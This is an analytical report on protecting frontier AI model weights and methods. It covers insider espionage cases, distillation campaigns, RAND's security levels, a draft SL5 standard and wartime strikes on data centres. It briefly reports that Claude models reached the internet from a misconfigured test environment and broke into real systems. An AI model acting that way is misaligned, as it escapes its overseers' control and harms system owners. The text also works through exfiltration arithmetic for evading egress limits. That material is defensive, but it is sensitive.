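The public evidence does not establish that he was working for a foreign state. Prosecutors say he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government. *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* (Metz and Mekelburg) also reports a claim that a member of the royal family was trying to recruit him for an AI project. His lawyers deny any covert ties, and a man looking for work in his own country would have innocent reasons for such contacts.

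According to a defence motion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report, prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete. A judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond on 24 November, and by 3 December prosecutors were asking to have it revoked, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

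### Why know-how is hard to contain

At Ding's trial the defence argued that many of Google's employees and contractors could see much of the material he took. The argument did not persuade the jury, but wide access is a security risk that is hard to avoid, because engineers have to know a method to use it and each person who learns it could leak it.

RAND identifies four things that affect how easily an insight can leak: how complicated it is, how many people need it, where it exists, and whether outsiders can work it out from the finished product. A large training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, too many for anyone to memorise. But participants in a RAND workshop thought an idea as compact as the one at the centre of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through a chat at a party.

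RAND's evidence here is expert judgement rather than a count of thefts. Twenty specialists attended the workshop in May 2025, and the researchers combined their views with a literature review to list 44 ways insights could leak. The specialists considered human spying and careless staff a serious danger with attackers at every level, from amateurs to the most capable states.

RAND's framework has five insight security levels, one for each grade of attacker. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, a programme to detect disloyal staff, and separated networks. The fourth and fifth may require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. A company might be unable to arrange some of these without government help. At each level above the first, the company divides information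 more strictly, so fewer people know a whole method.

These measures are added to protection for the weights, because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. A company could still protect its weights strongly and its methods much less, if it thought thieves mainly wanted the weights. The higher levels may slow a company's own work, because they stop researchers from talking to one another, which is partly how they make progress. RAND leaves each company to decide which insights justify slower research. That decision depends largely on what RAND calls shelf life. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before other people discover them, while others may stay valuable for years.

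### The warning about distillation

The most extensive copying described in public needed no access to a developer's offices or internal systems. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying the behaviour of American models. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024.

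In the simplest kind of distillation, a training program treats the stronger model's answer as text for the weaker model to predict. If the question is x and the answer consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the program adjusts the weaker model's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the answer and p is the probability that the weaker model gives to each one. If the answer includes the intermediate steps of the reasoning, the weaker model learns to produce those too. The agencies say that the Chinese firms tried to extract such steps, usually called chain of thought.

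The firms allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and used resellers to hide where the requests came from. Just Security reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of such accounts, including round-the-clock use.

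The agencies also claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement. This is unlikely by volume, since 16 million exchanges of 1,000 tokens each would yield 16 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a 20-trillion-token training set. Distilled answers could still be central to the later stages of training, which use much less data and teach a model to reason, write code and act as an agent. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports the agencies' claim that Moonshot took "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable to train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models.

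The dispute over DeepSeek's costs shows how hard it is to measure the benefit of distillation. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. The agencies object that this leaves out the cost of the distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. But the figure would have understated the full cost even without distillation. RAND notes that DeepSeek had said the figure excluded earlier research, and that analysts put the company's hardware spending at well over $500 million.

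The warning is an official accusation that no court has tested. The agencies think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered them. Distillation without permission also happens outside China. According to Engadget, Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Large-scale copying by Chinese firms is still likely, because American developers had made similar accusations months earlier and the agencies name particular firms and models. It is much less certain how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models.

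### No confirmed theft of weights in these cases

None of these three cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier developer's weights by a state. Ding took computer designs, the OpenAI case concerns recordings, and the six Chinese firms allegedly collected answers from AI models. The second premise, that a rival can steal an AI advantage, is therefore well supported for methods and model behaviour, but for weights it depends on technical judgement.

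A successful theft of weights might well stay secret, even if somebody noticed it. The developer may not want to alarm customers and investors. An intelligence agency that discovered the theft might keep quiet to protect its source. If a state used the stolen model only for its own spying, outsiders would have little chance to recognise it.

The distillation campaigns are a small piece of evidence in the other direction. A company that already had Claude's weights could query its own copy, and would have little reason to pay for thousands of accounts that Anthropic might close. So these six firms probably did not have the weights of the models they were copying. An intelligence service could still have them and withhold them from companies for fear of revealing the theft.

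Spies could also get close to model weights by renting space in the same data centre. Many data centres lease racks to several companies, which share the building's power, cooling and network connections. Sara Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies are already tenants in the same buildings. A hostile tenant could enter legitimately, then plant a listening device or alter a neighbour's hardware.

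This would not be a simple way to steal a model, because the spy would still have to access the weights while they were unencrypted and send them out. It also matters less at a campus like New Carlisle, where one developer uses all the chips, than at smaller shared sites where a company runs copies of its model for customers. But a thief needs only one copy, and the least protected building that holds one may be far from where the developer trained the model.

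### How much time a stolen model buys

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones. Even a state with no AI industry can therefore have something about as good as the best closed model of four months earlier. What a theft adds is the time before a comparable model becomes free:

months gained = lag + head start − delay

The lag is the four months. The head start is how long before the model's public release the thief takes it, and is negative if the theft comes after the release. The delay is the time the thief needs to get the model running, assumed here to be one month.

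| When the thief takes the model | Lag | Head start | Delay | Months gained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three months after release | 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| On the day of release | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Three months before release | 4 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Six months before release | 4 | 6 | 1 | 9 |

A model that has been on sale for a few months is therefore a poor target for an expensive operation, unless the thief wants something that open-weight models lack. The lag is an estimate of general capability and could be much longer for a particular skill, such as breaking into networks. It may also depend on distillation, because several of the accused companies publish their models' weights. If American developers stopped the copying, open-weight models might fall further behind and stolen weights would become more valuable.

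The calculation also assumes that the developer eventually releases the model and that others catch up in the usual time. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public and, according to Engadget, created Fable to offer some of its abilities more widely. A customer who could buy only Fable would gain more from stealing Mythos than the table indicates. Refusals also increase what a thief gains. A developer can release a model that is good at finding software flaws but refuses to help with attacks, and those refusals would not stop a thief who has the weights.

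The value of stolen methods is easier to express as a saving in chips. RAND cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. At that rate, methods that are t months ahead reduce the computing needed by a factor of

2^(t/8)

A four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 1.4 times as many chips, a one-year lead to 2.8 times as many, and a two-year lead to 8 times as many. A developer with an eighth of its rival's chips could in principle match it by using methods two years ahead, but it is hard to believe that any company has such a lead. The trend is an average over many improvements, so a single stolen method might be worth much more or nothing.

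### The chips a thief needs

Running a stolen model takes far less hardware than training one. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, uses all of them for every token, and learned from 20 trillion tokens. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. Learning from one takes about six, because the training program also has to calculate the slopes. The whole training run then takes

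6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in training. The training run would occupy 30,000 H100s for nearly four months.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so 25 of them could hold the model's two terabytes of 16-bit weights. Four ordinary servers, with 32 H100s in total, would leave some working space. If the chips ran at 10 per cent of their peak speed, the four servers would produce about 1,600 tokens a second, enough to run 32 copies of the model at once at 50 tokens a second each. Models that use only part of their weights for each token need less computing to train and run.

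Any capable intelligence service could obtain four servers, even in a country barred by US export controls from buying advanced chips in bulk. A small team looking for flaws in foreign software might not need many more. Offering the stolen model to a whole economy would take many thousands of chips. Using it to develop better models would too, because AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as the stolen model.

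A shortage of chips would limit what a thief gains from a model that speeds up AI research. For example, the model might let its owner progress three times as fast, while a rival starts four months behind. Without a theft, the owner would make 36 months of progress in a year, measured at the old pace, and the rival 12, widening the gap from 4 months to 28. If the rival stole the model at the start and had as many chips as the owner, it would catch up and stay level. If it had so few chips that the model made its research only 1.5 times as fast, it would make 18 months of progress and end the year 18 months behind.

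In this example, the theft saves the poorly equipped rival 10 months and the well-equipped one 28, whereas stealing an ordinary model on the day of its release saves about three. The threefold speed-up is only an assumption, and a smaller one would shrink these differences. But if models do begin to speed up research by roughly that much, the developer's greatest loss would be the theft of an unreleased model by a rival that already has many chips.

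## Security levels for model weights

How well a developer must guard its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. Good passwords and prompt software updates will defeat most casual hackers, but not an intelligence service that can spend years and hundreds of millions of dollars on a single theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore defines five levels of attacker and five matching levels of defence. Officials and journalists now use these levels as a common scale, although RAND meant them as a guide for security teams, not a certification standard.

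### Ways in and grades of attacker

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to a model's weights. Many are familiar hacking methods, such as exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee out of a password, or finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine. Five are specific to AI, including tampering with the software that developers use to build models. Others involve bugging a building, breaking into it, bribing staff, planting a job applicant or corrupting a supplier, and the most extreme is a military takeover.

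Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device. A theft would usually combine several methods, for example a stolen password to enter the network and a software flaw to reach the weights. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief can choose another route.

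RAND grades attackers by "operational capacity", the resources behind a single operation:

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days | $1,000 | No tools or access prepared |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking tools |
| OC3 | Criminal gang or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months | $1 million | Major hacking tools, or existing access to the target |
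| OC4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million | State powers, such as intercepting communications |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades and methods years ahead of public knowledge |

The budgets are upper limits, and each grade includes the abilities of those below it. The same state can appear in two rows because, according to RAND, the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. An employee with ordinary access counts as OC3, so the first two levels of defence are not designed to stop a case like Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files.

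### How RAND made its estimates

RAND scored each grade of attacker from 1 to 5 on each of the 38 methods, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company with basic security. An operation counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. In one example from RAND's summary, an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 per cent chance.

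These numbers are based on the judgement of 32 experts whom RAND interviewed, including 14 from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. RAND collected their estimates, showed them the provisional scores, and held workshops to debate them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are RAND's estimate of the central opinion rather than true averages. RAND discarded claims that an attack was impossible for a group that had already carried it out.

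The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, and about physical attacks, suppliers and human spying. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that matter most to national security. RAND gives reasons to think the scores are too low. Officials told its researchers that most top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a state that already owns an attack tool can reuse it for much less than it cost to develop.

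The scores also refer to one attempt. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt to steal the weights has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is 67 per cent. A company that several states want to steal from should therefore not be much reassured by a low estimate for a single attempt.

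The scores describe 2024, before models could carry out long attacks on their own. Ten criminals with a model like Mythos may now be able to do some of what RAND expected of a hundred professionals. If so, the OC3 row is out of date, but nobody has publicly repeated the exercise.

### What each level adds

A system at a given security level should probably stop attackers of the same-numbered grade. RAND is more cautious about SL5, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop them. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

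| Level | Main measures added |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Regular software updates, multifactor login, access records, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted, monitoring of every copy, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | A few central stores, access only through restricted software, a programme against disloyal staff, tests by elite outside hackers |
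| SL4 | Isolated storage, confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with physical access, a very short list of trusted suppliers, security ahead of availability |

RAND also asks for independent layers of protection, so that a thief who defeats one still faces the next. It calls for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

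SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which the US government applies to contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 includes the strictest ordinary requirements for cloud companies that serve civilian agencies. SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to the most tightly held Top Secret material.

At SL3, the company has to start assuming that the attacker is already inside, as an employee or as an outsider using an employee's account. It responds mainly by reducing the number of programs, people and connections that can access the weights. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone to enforce the most important rules, because a state may know of flaws that the software's makers have not found. The company has to build those rules into hardware, which may mean changing how it sets up data centres.

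The experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. They disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The upper levels are best read as an informed guess at what would be needed, since RAND had no example of a company that had withstood such an attack.

### A draft standard for SL5

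RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. An industry group called the SL5 Task Force has since published a first draft of more detailed requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The version updated in June 2026 has 43 controls in 10 families, including access, staff, suppliers and physical protection.

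The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large US government catalogue of security controls that leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For instance, one control requires two people to approve certain actions but doesn't specify which. Thiergart and colleagues recommend applying it above all to operations on the most sensitive weights and the keys that protect them, and they want at least one approver to be a specially vetted custodian. The overlay shows a company that already follows the catalogue what SL5 would add.

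The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years. A chip designer has to include security features before sending the design for manufacture, so a buyer who asks later must wait for the next generation of chips. A company can install better software fairly quickly, but it can't shield a finished building or vet hundreds of people in a month. By 2028 or 2029, the Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding they need it.

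The draft is meant mainly for a company whose AI can nearly automate AI research. Such a company might earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access, so it could afford to cut the model off from the internet. This avoids one of the hardest problems in the 2024 framework, but a company selling access to its best model could not use the design for the machines that serve customers. RAND said that protecting such a service to SL5 would need new research, and recommended sealed devices that could run a model without revealing the weights.

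Thiergart and colleagues leave three large problems open. They don't know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without the government's files and legal powers. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an enemy has altered to plant hidden behaviour in a model. It is also unclear whether encryption can adequately protect long-distance links between sites from attack by a state.

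NIST's draft on AI data centres, SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, divides the computing environment into four zones, for computing, storage, outside access and management, and compares it with a scientific supercomputer to find gaps in existing guidance. One threat it discusses is to the baseboard management controller, a small processor that lets administrators control a server remotely even when its main system is off. The draft starts from the parts of the machine, which makes it more useful to an engineer configuring a cluster than RAND's approach of starting from an attacker and working out the defence. RAND's approach is more useful to someone deciding how much security a model needs. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security (2026)*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that procurement rules or contracts may later incorporate the finished guideline, as happened with SP 800-53.

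### Fewer copies and no one alone with the weights

The cheapest way to protect weights is to keep fewer copies. A developer can remove them from laptops and research machines and put them in a few central stores, where it can record who opens them. It can't fully centralise the weights of a model it offers to the public, because the service may need thousands of copies in the chips' memory. But the engineers who run that service rarely need to read the weights directly. RAND recommends that they work through software that can run, test or adjust the model but has no command for copying it.

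Cutting the number of people with access has a similar effect. If, for illustration, each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming a spy in a given year, the formula above gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one spy among 1,000 people and 3 per cent among 30. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number with access should fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible. The number matters less with restricted software, because someone who can query a model but not copy it is much less dangerous.

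Two-person control means that one disloyal employee is not enough. A company can enforce it mathematically by splitting the key K that decrypts the weights into two parts:

K = A ⊕ B

Here A is a random string of bits as long as the key, B is calculated to make the equation true, and ⊕ compares A and B bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key. Thiergart and colleagues would also require two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold the protected systems. This rule won't help if a spy recruits both people, or if the second approves whatever the first requests.

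The draft proposes five grades of vetting to reduce that risk. The highest includes interviews with the employee and their references, close monitoring, and restrictions on later jobs. A company would repeat the checks every 13 months for the highest grade and every 18 months for the lowest. The company can search lawful private sources, but it can't look up whether an intelligence agency already suspects the applicant.

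### Protecting weights while the chips use them

Encrypting a stored file is easy, but a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can multiply them. Confidential computing is supposed to ensure that this happens only inside a protected part of the hardware, where even the machine's administrator cannot read them. It works in several steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in the chip.
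2. When the chip starts, it computes a short digital fingerprint of its own start-up software and signs it.
3. A separate key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
4. If both are correct, the server sends the key for the weights in a form that only that chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts anything it sends back to the rest of the machine.

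A hacker who has taken over the host computer should then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step for weight security, though in 2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use.

By March 2026, commercial chips still fell short of what Thiergart and colleagues wanted. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relied on the ordinary processor beside them to isolate memory and verify code, so a flaw in that processor could expose the accelerator. Manufacturers also did not promise protection against someone with physical access to the chip. A thief might also combine permitted operations to do something forbidden. For example, one approved program might move weights into a working area and another might export the contents of that area. Researchers have proposed making the chip check the order of its tasks as well as each task, but this is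 not yet a standard feature.

### Isolated networks and trusted suppliers

An air-gapped network has no connection to any outside network. The SL5 draft puts research, training and internal use of the model on such a network, with the weights in more tightly closed areas inside it, called weight enclaves. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers cannot type commands there. They can try new code more freely in the wider network, where AI models may also run experiments in confined environments.

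Isolation makes theft much harder but not impossible, because data, software updates and equipment still have to come in. In the best-known breach of an isolated system, malicious software that probably arrived on a USB drive sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, which had no internet connection. Mistakes can also undo isolation, and a thief could exploit them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes three incidents to a misconfigured test environment, run by another firm, from which Claude models reached the internet and broke into real computer systems.

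The company also has to trust its suppliers. At SL3, RAND recommends that it monitor and secure the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, because attackers can get in through a cooling unit with a network connection. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection, checks for counterfeit parts, and tests on a sample of accelerators to confirm that they block the host computer from accessing protected memory and reject unsigned software.

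Testing a sample of chips works well for finding design faults but poorly for finding rare sabotage. If an enemy had altered one accelerator in 1,000, a random sample of 100 would include no altered ones about 90 per cent of the time. Buying from several suppliers would help, but few companies make the most advanced chips. A developer therefore has to assume that some hardware may have been tampered with, and design the system so that one altered chip cannot send the weights out.

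### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps the rate at which data can leave a system. It is attractive because it can still work after other defences have failed. If a model has N parameters stored at b bits each, and the limit is r bits a second, the weights take

t = N × b / r

seconds to leave.

A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8.4 trillion bits. A thief could copy it out in 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit a second, an ordinary speed for an office connection. At 1 megabit a second, it would take 97 days. The thief could cut this to 49 days by first compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which would make the model slightly worse.

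Even if nobody noticed it, a 97-day transfer would use up the roughly three months that a thief gains by stealing a model on its release day. But a thief who started six months before release would still gain roughly six months. Against the most valuable thefts, the transfer limit mainly gives defenders time to detect the theft, so it needs to be combined with good monitoring.

The limit on outgoing data must be built into hardware to withstand a serious attack, because a hacker who controls the software could raise it. RAND requires a hardware limit at SL4, and the SL5 draft puts one on the boundary of each weight enclave. Larger transfers would have to leave on encrypted drives. This could rule out the current way of training one model across several distant sites, which exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, without much confidence, that couriers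 might carry drives between sites once a day.

Customer traffic makes it hard to set a limit on how fast data can leave. A token of English text takes up about 32 bits, so a copy of the model that produces 1,600 tokens a second sends out about 51 kilobits a second. A limit of 100 kilobits a second would leave room for busy periods, and a thief using that one connection would need more than two and a half years to copy the weights. But if the service runs 1,000 copies, each with the same limit, together they can send 100 megabits a second. A thief who took a different thousandth of the weights from each copy could have the whole model in about 23 hours.

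The developer could put a second, tighter limit on the whole site, but answers to customers would have to go through it too, and these may include images, software files and documents. A one-megabyte image would take 80 seconds to get through a limit of 100 kilobits per second, so the developer would have to raise the limit or send images by another route, which it would also have to protect. A thief might also hide pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers, where counting bits would not reveal them.

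RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and only a minor inconvenience, while others thought they would badly hurt legitimate use without stopping thieves. Both views can be right for different systems, because a limit should work well on an isolated research cluster that normally sends out very little, and much less well on a large public service.

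Similar arithmetic shows why SL5 requires shielding. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and its power use varies as it works, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from either. If such a leak carried 1,000 bits a second, stealing the model above would take more than 260 years, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second. A thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it.

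The SL5 draft requires racks that cut escaping signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. It also calls for shielded rooms, filtered power supplies and no wireless devices. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, existing data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of this protection outside classified sites. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how practical attacks that exploit these signals are, so a developer might sensibly put off expensive shielding until it has dealt with stray copies of the weights and careless access to them.

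### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. The accounts of the story do not identify who carried out the assessments or which measures were missing. According to newmoney's account, the rating is an estimate of how well the companies could resist an attack and does not mean that anyone has stolen a model.

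Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". In Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, added that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

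Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, admitted its measures were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques. The company also said that no leading AI developer had reached the necessary level of security. That claim suits Anthropic's interests, though it may well be true. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), cyber capability drove more of the report's changes than anything else, including changes to the appendix on weight security, even though the company's safety policy has no separate risk category for it.

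OpenAI has been less specific. According to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, the company told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it had many layers of protection, some of which use AI. An earlier *Financial Times* story from 2025, relayed in Babel's *FT*, gave more detail, describing fingerprint checks, isolated computers for much of the company's own technology, and a rule that nothing connects to the internet without specific approval. Staff working on a secret model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it with them.

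Several of these measures belong to SL3 or above, but a company needs more than some of a level's measures to claim that level. For example, the fingerprint scanners could be irrelevant if a single copy of the weights is unmonitored. It is very likely that neither company had reached SL4 by December 2026, since Anthropic admits it had not and OpenAI has not claimed that it had. Whether they fully met SL3 is uncertain, because the evidence is Rosen's opinion and two anonymous sources.

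In May 2024 RAND named seven urgent steps, including fewer copies, fewer people with access, outside testing and confidential computing, and judged all of them feasible within a year. Apart from confidential computing, most of these belong to SL3 or below. If the assessments are right, companies had still not finished this work two and a half years later, although RAND thought a company could do it without any government help. This is some evidence that companies are unwilling, as well as unable, to do enough, though the rapid growth of their staff and computing sites also gave them more to secure.

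### Slower research

The most serious objection to SL5 is that it would slow AI development, because researchers could no longer try things as quickly or talk as freely. Rosen accepts this. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports Rosen's view that better protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control of suppliers and limiting employees' access. In World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*, Rosen says these measures would slow the companies down and have a real economic cost. Nobody has published a measurement of that cost.

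A rough calculation shows when SL5 might be worth the delay to research. If SL5 slows research by a tenth, a developer loses 1.2 months of progress in a year. If a theft would save a rival three months, SL5 protects more of the developer's lead than it gives up only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. If AI has tripled the pace of research, the developer loses 3.6 months of progress at the old pace, but a theft at the start of the year could save a well-equipped rival 28, so a reduction of 13 percentage points is enough. This counts only the lead over the rival, not the harm that a stolen model without refusals could do.

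On these assumptions, SL5 is hard to justify for an ordinary model about to go on sale, but much easier to justify for an unreleased model that speeds up research, which is the kind the Task Force has in mind. Its separation of enclaves from a less restricted research network should also reduce the burden, since most researchers could work without direct access to the weights.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who helped to write RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national programme of two to three years to develop the tools and buildings needed for SL5. Companies or agencies would use them only if a model became important enough, so Nevo argues that the country can prepare without slowing anyone down yet. This is a good answer to the objection that preparation would slow research, but it deals less well with the disruption when a company has to adopt SL5. That might happen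 in the middle of a race, when losing a few months would do the most harm and managers would have the strongest reason to wait.

### Cost and feasibility

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He wants the Department of Defense or the Department of Energy to lead construction, and the government to own the sites while public-private partnerships operate them, as they do the US national laboratories. The estimated cost of Amazon's New Carlisle campus is in the same range, and much of the money would go to chips and power equipment that a developer needs anyway. Nevo does not give the more useful figure, which is the extra cost of making a large site secure.

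He would start with small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. The sites would test the equipment, train staff and serve government users. They could also hold a model whose developer discovered only after training that it was dangerous. This is a sensible way to find out what SL5 costs before paying for a full site.

Nevo argues that the market alone won't pay for this, because a company doesn't bear all the harm from a theft and may fall behind competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. He cites Google DeepMind's plan at the time to apply only SL2 to a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would not protect against insiders or criminal gangs. OpenAI's policy for comparable models made no concrete security commitments. These documents date from 2025 and the companies have since done more, but the incentive he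 describes remains.

Another objection is that SL5 cannot be reached, or not in time. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, notes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve in months. He concludes that work should start immediately, but the same gap could equally be a reason to doubt that it will finish in time. The Task Force itself forecasts, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that on the present course AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

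The sprint is supposed to shorten that delay. Nevo proposes that government research agencies develop safer software and tamper-resistant hardware, and share protective technology that has so far been secret. Other agencies would give companies classified warnings about planned attacks and help them vet staff. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the companies' systems four times a year, using methods that private testers don't have, and the companies would have to fix the weaknesses these agencies found. These exercises may be the most valuable part of the plan, because they would replace some of the guesswork in the security levels with evidence and could begin before anyone had built a secure data centre.

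Reaching SL4 would help even a company that fell short of SL5. A foreign state would have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal the model, instead of one of the hundred or more ordinary ones it can run each year. The state might still decide the model was worth it, but it would have to give up another important target, and a smaller country might not be able to try at all.

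## Data centres as targets in war

Destroying a data centre takes far less skill than copying the weights inside it. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, which responded by launching hundreds of drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March Iran hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates with Shahed 136 drones, cheap propeller-driven aircraft that carry explosives and crash into their targets. Another drone landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

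### The damage and the repairs

Amazon first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one site in the Emirates. On the afternoon of 2 March, Pacific time, the company attributed the damage to drones, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that putting out fires had caused water damage.

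AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) explains how Amazon normally copes with losing a building. It groups its data centres into regions. Each region has at least three availability zones, which are separate clusters of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another. A customer can keep copies of its data and software in several zones, so that a fire in one does not stop its business. Suppose each of three zones had an independent chance p of failing in a given month, and p was one in 1,000. The chance of losing at least two would be

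3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

or three in a million. But the failures are no longer independent if an enemy attacks several zones on purpose. Spare capacity is also a problem, because one zone can do the work of three only if each normally runs at a third of its capacity or less. It would be very expensive to keep that much equipment idle.

Iran put two of Amazon's three zones in the Emirates out of action. Tech Policy Press lists three large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem among the businesses that reported outages. AP still described the disruption in the first days as limited, because it did not spread to the rest of Amazon's worldwide network.

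Amazon's whole Bahrain region became unavailable in April after disruption to a second zone, though most customers had moved their work elsewhere by then. According to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Amazon announced on 15 September that it could not restore the Bahrain region or one of its zones in the Emirates. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying it could not restore data "hosted exclusively" in the lost Emirati zone, so customers who kept their only copy there have probably lost it permanently.

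### What Amazon confirmed and what Iran claimed

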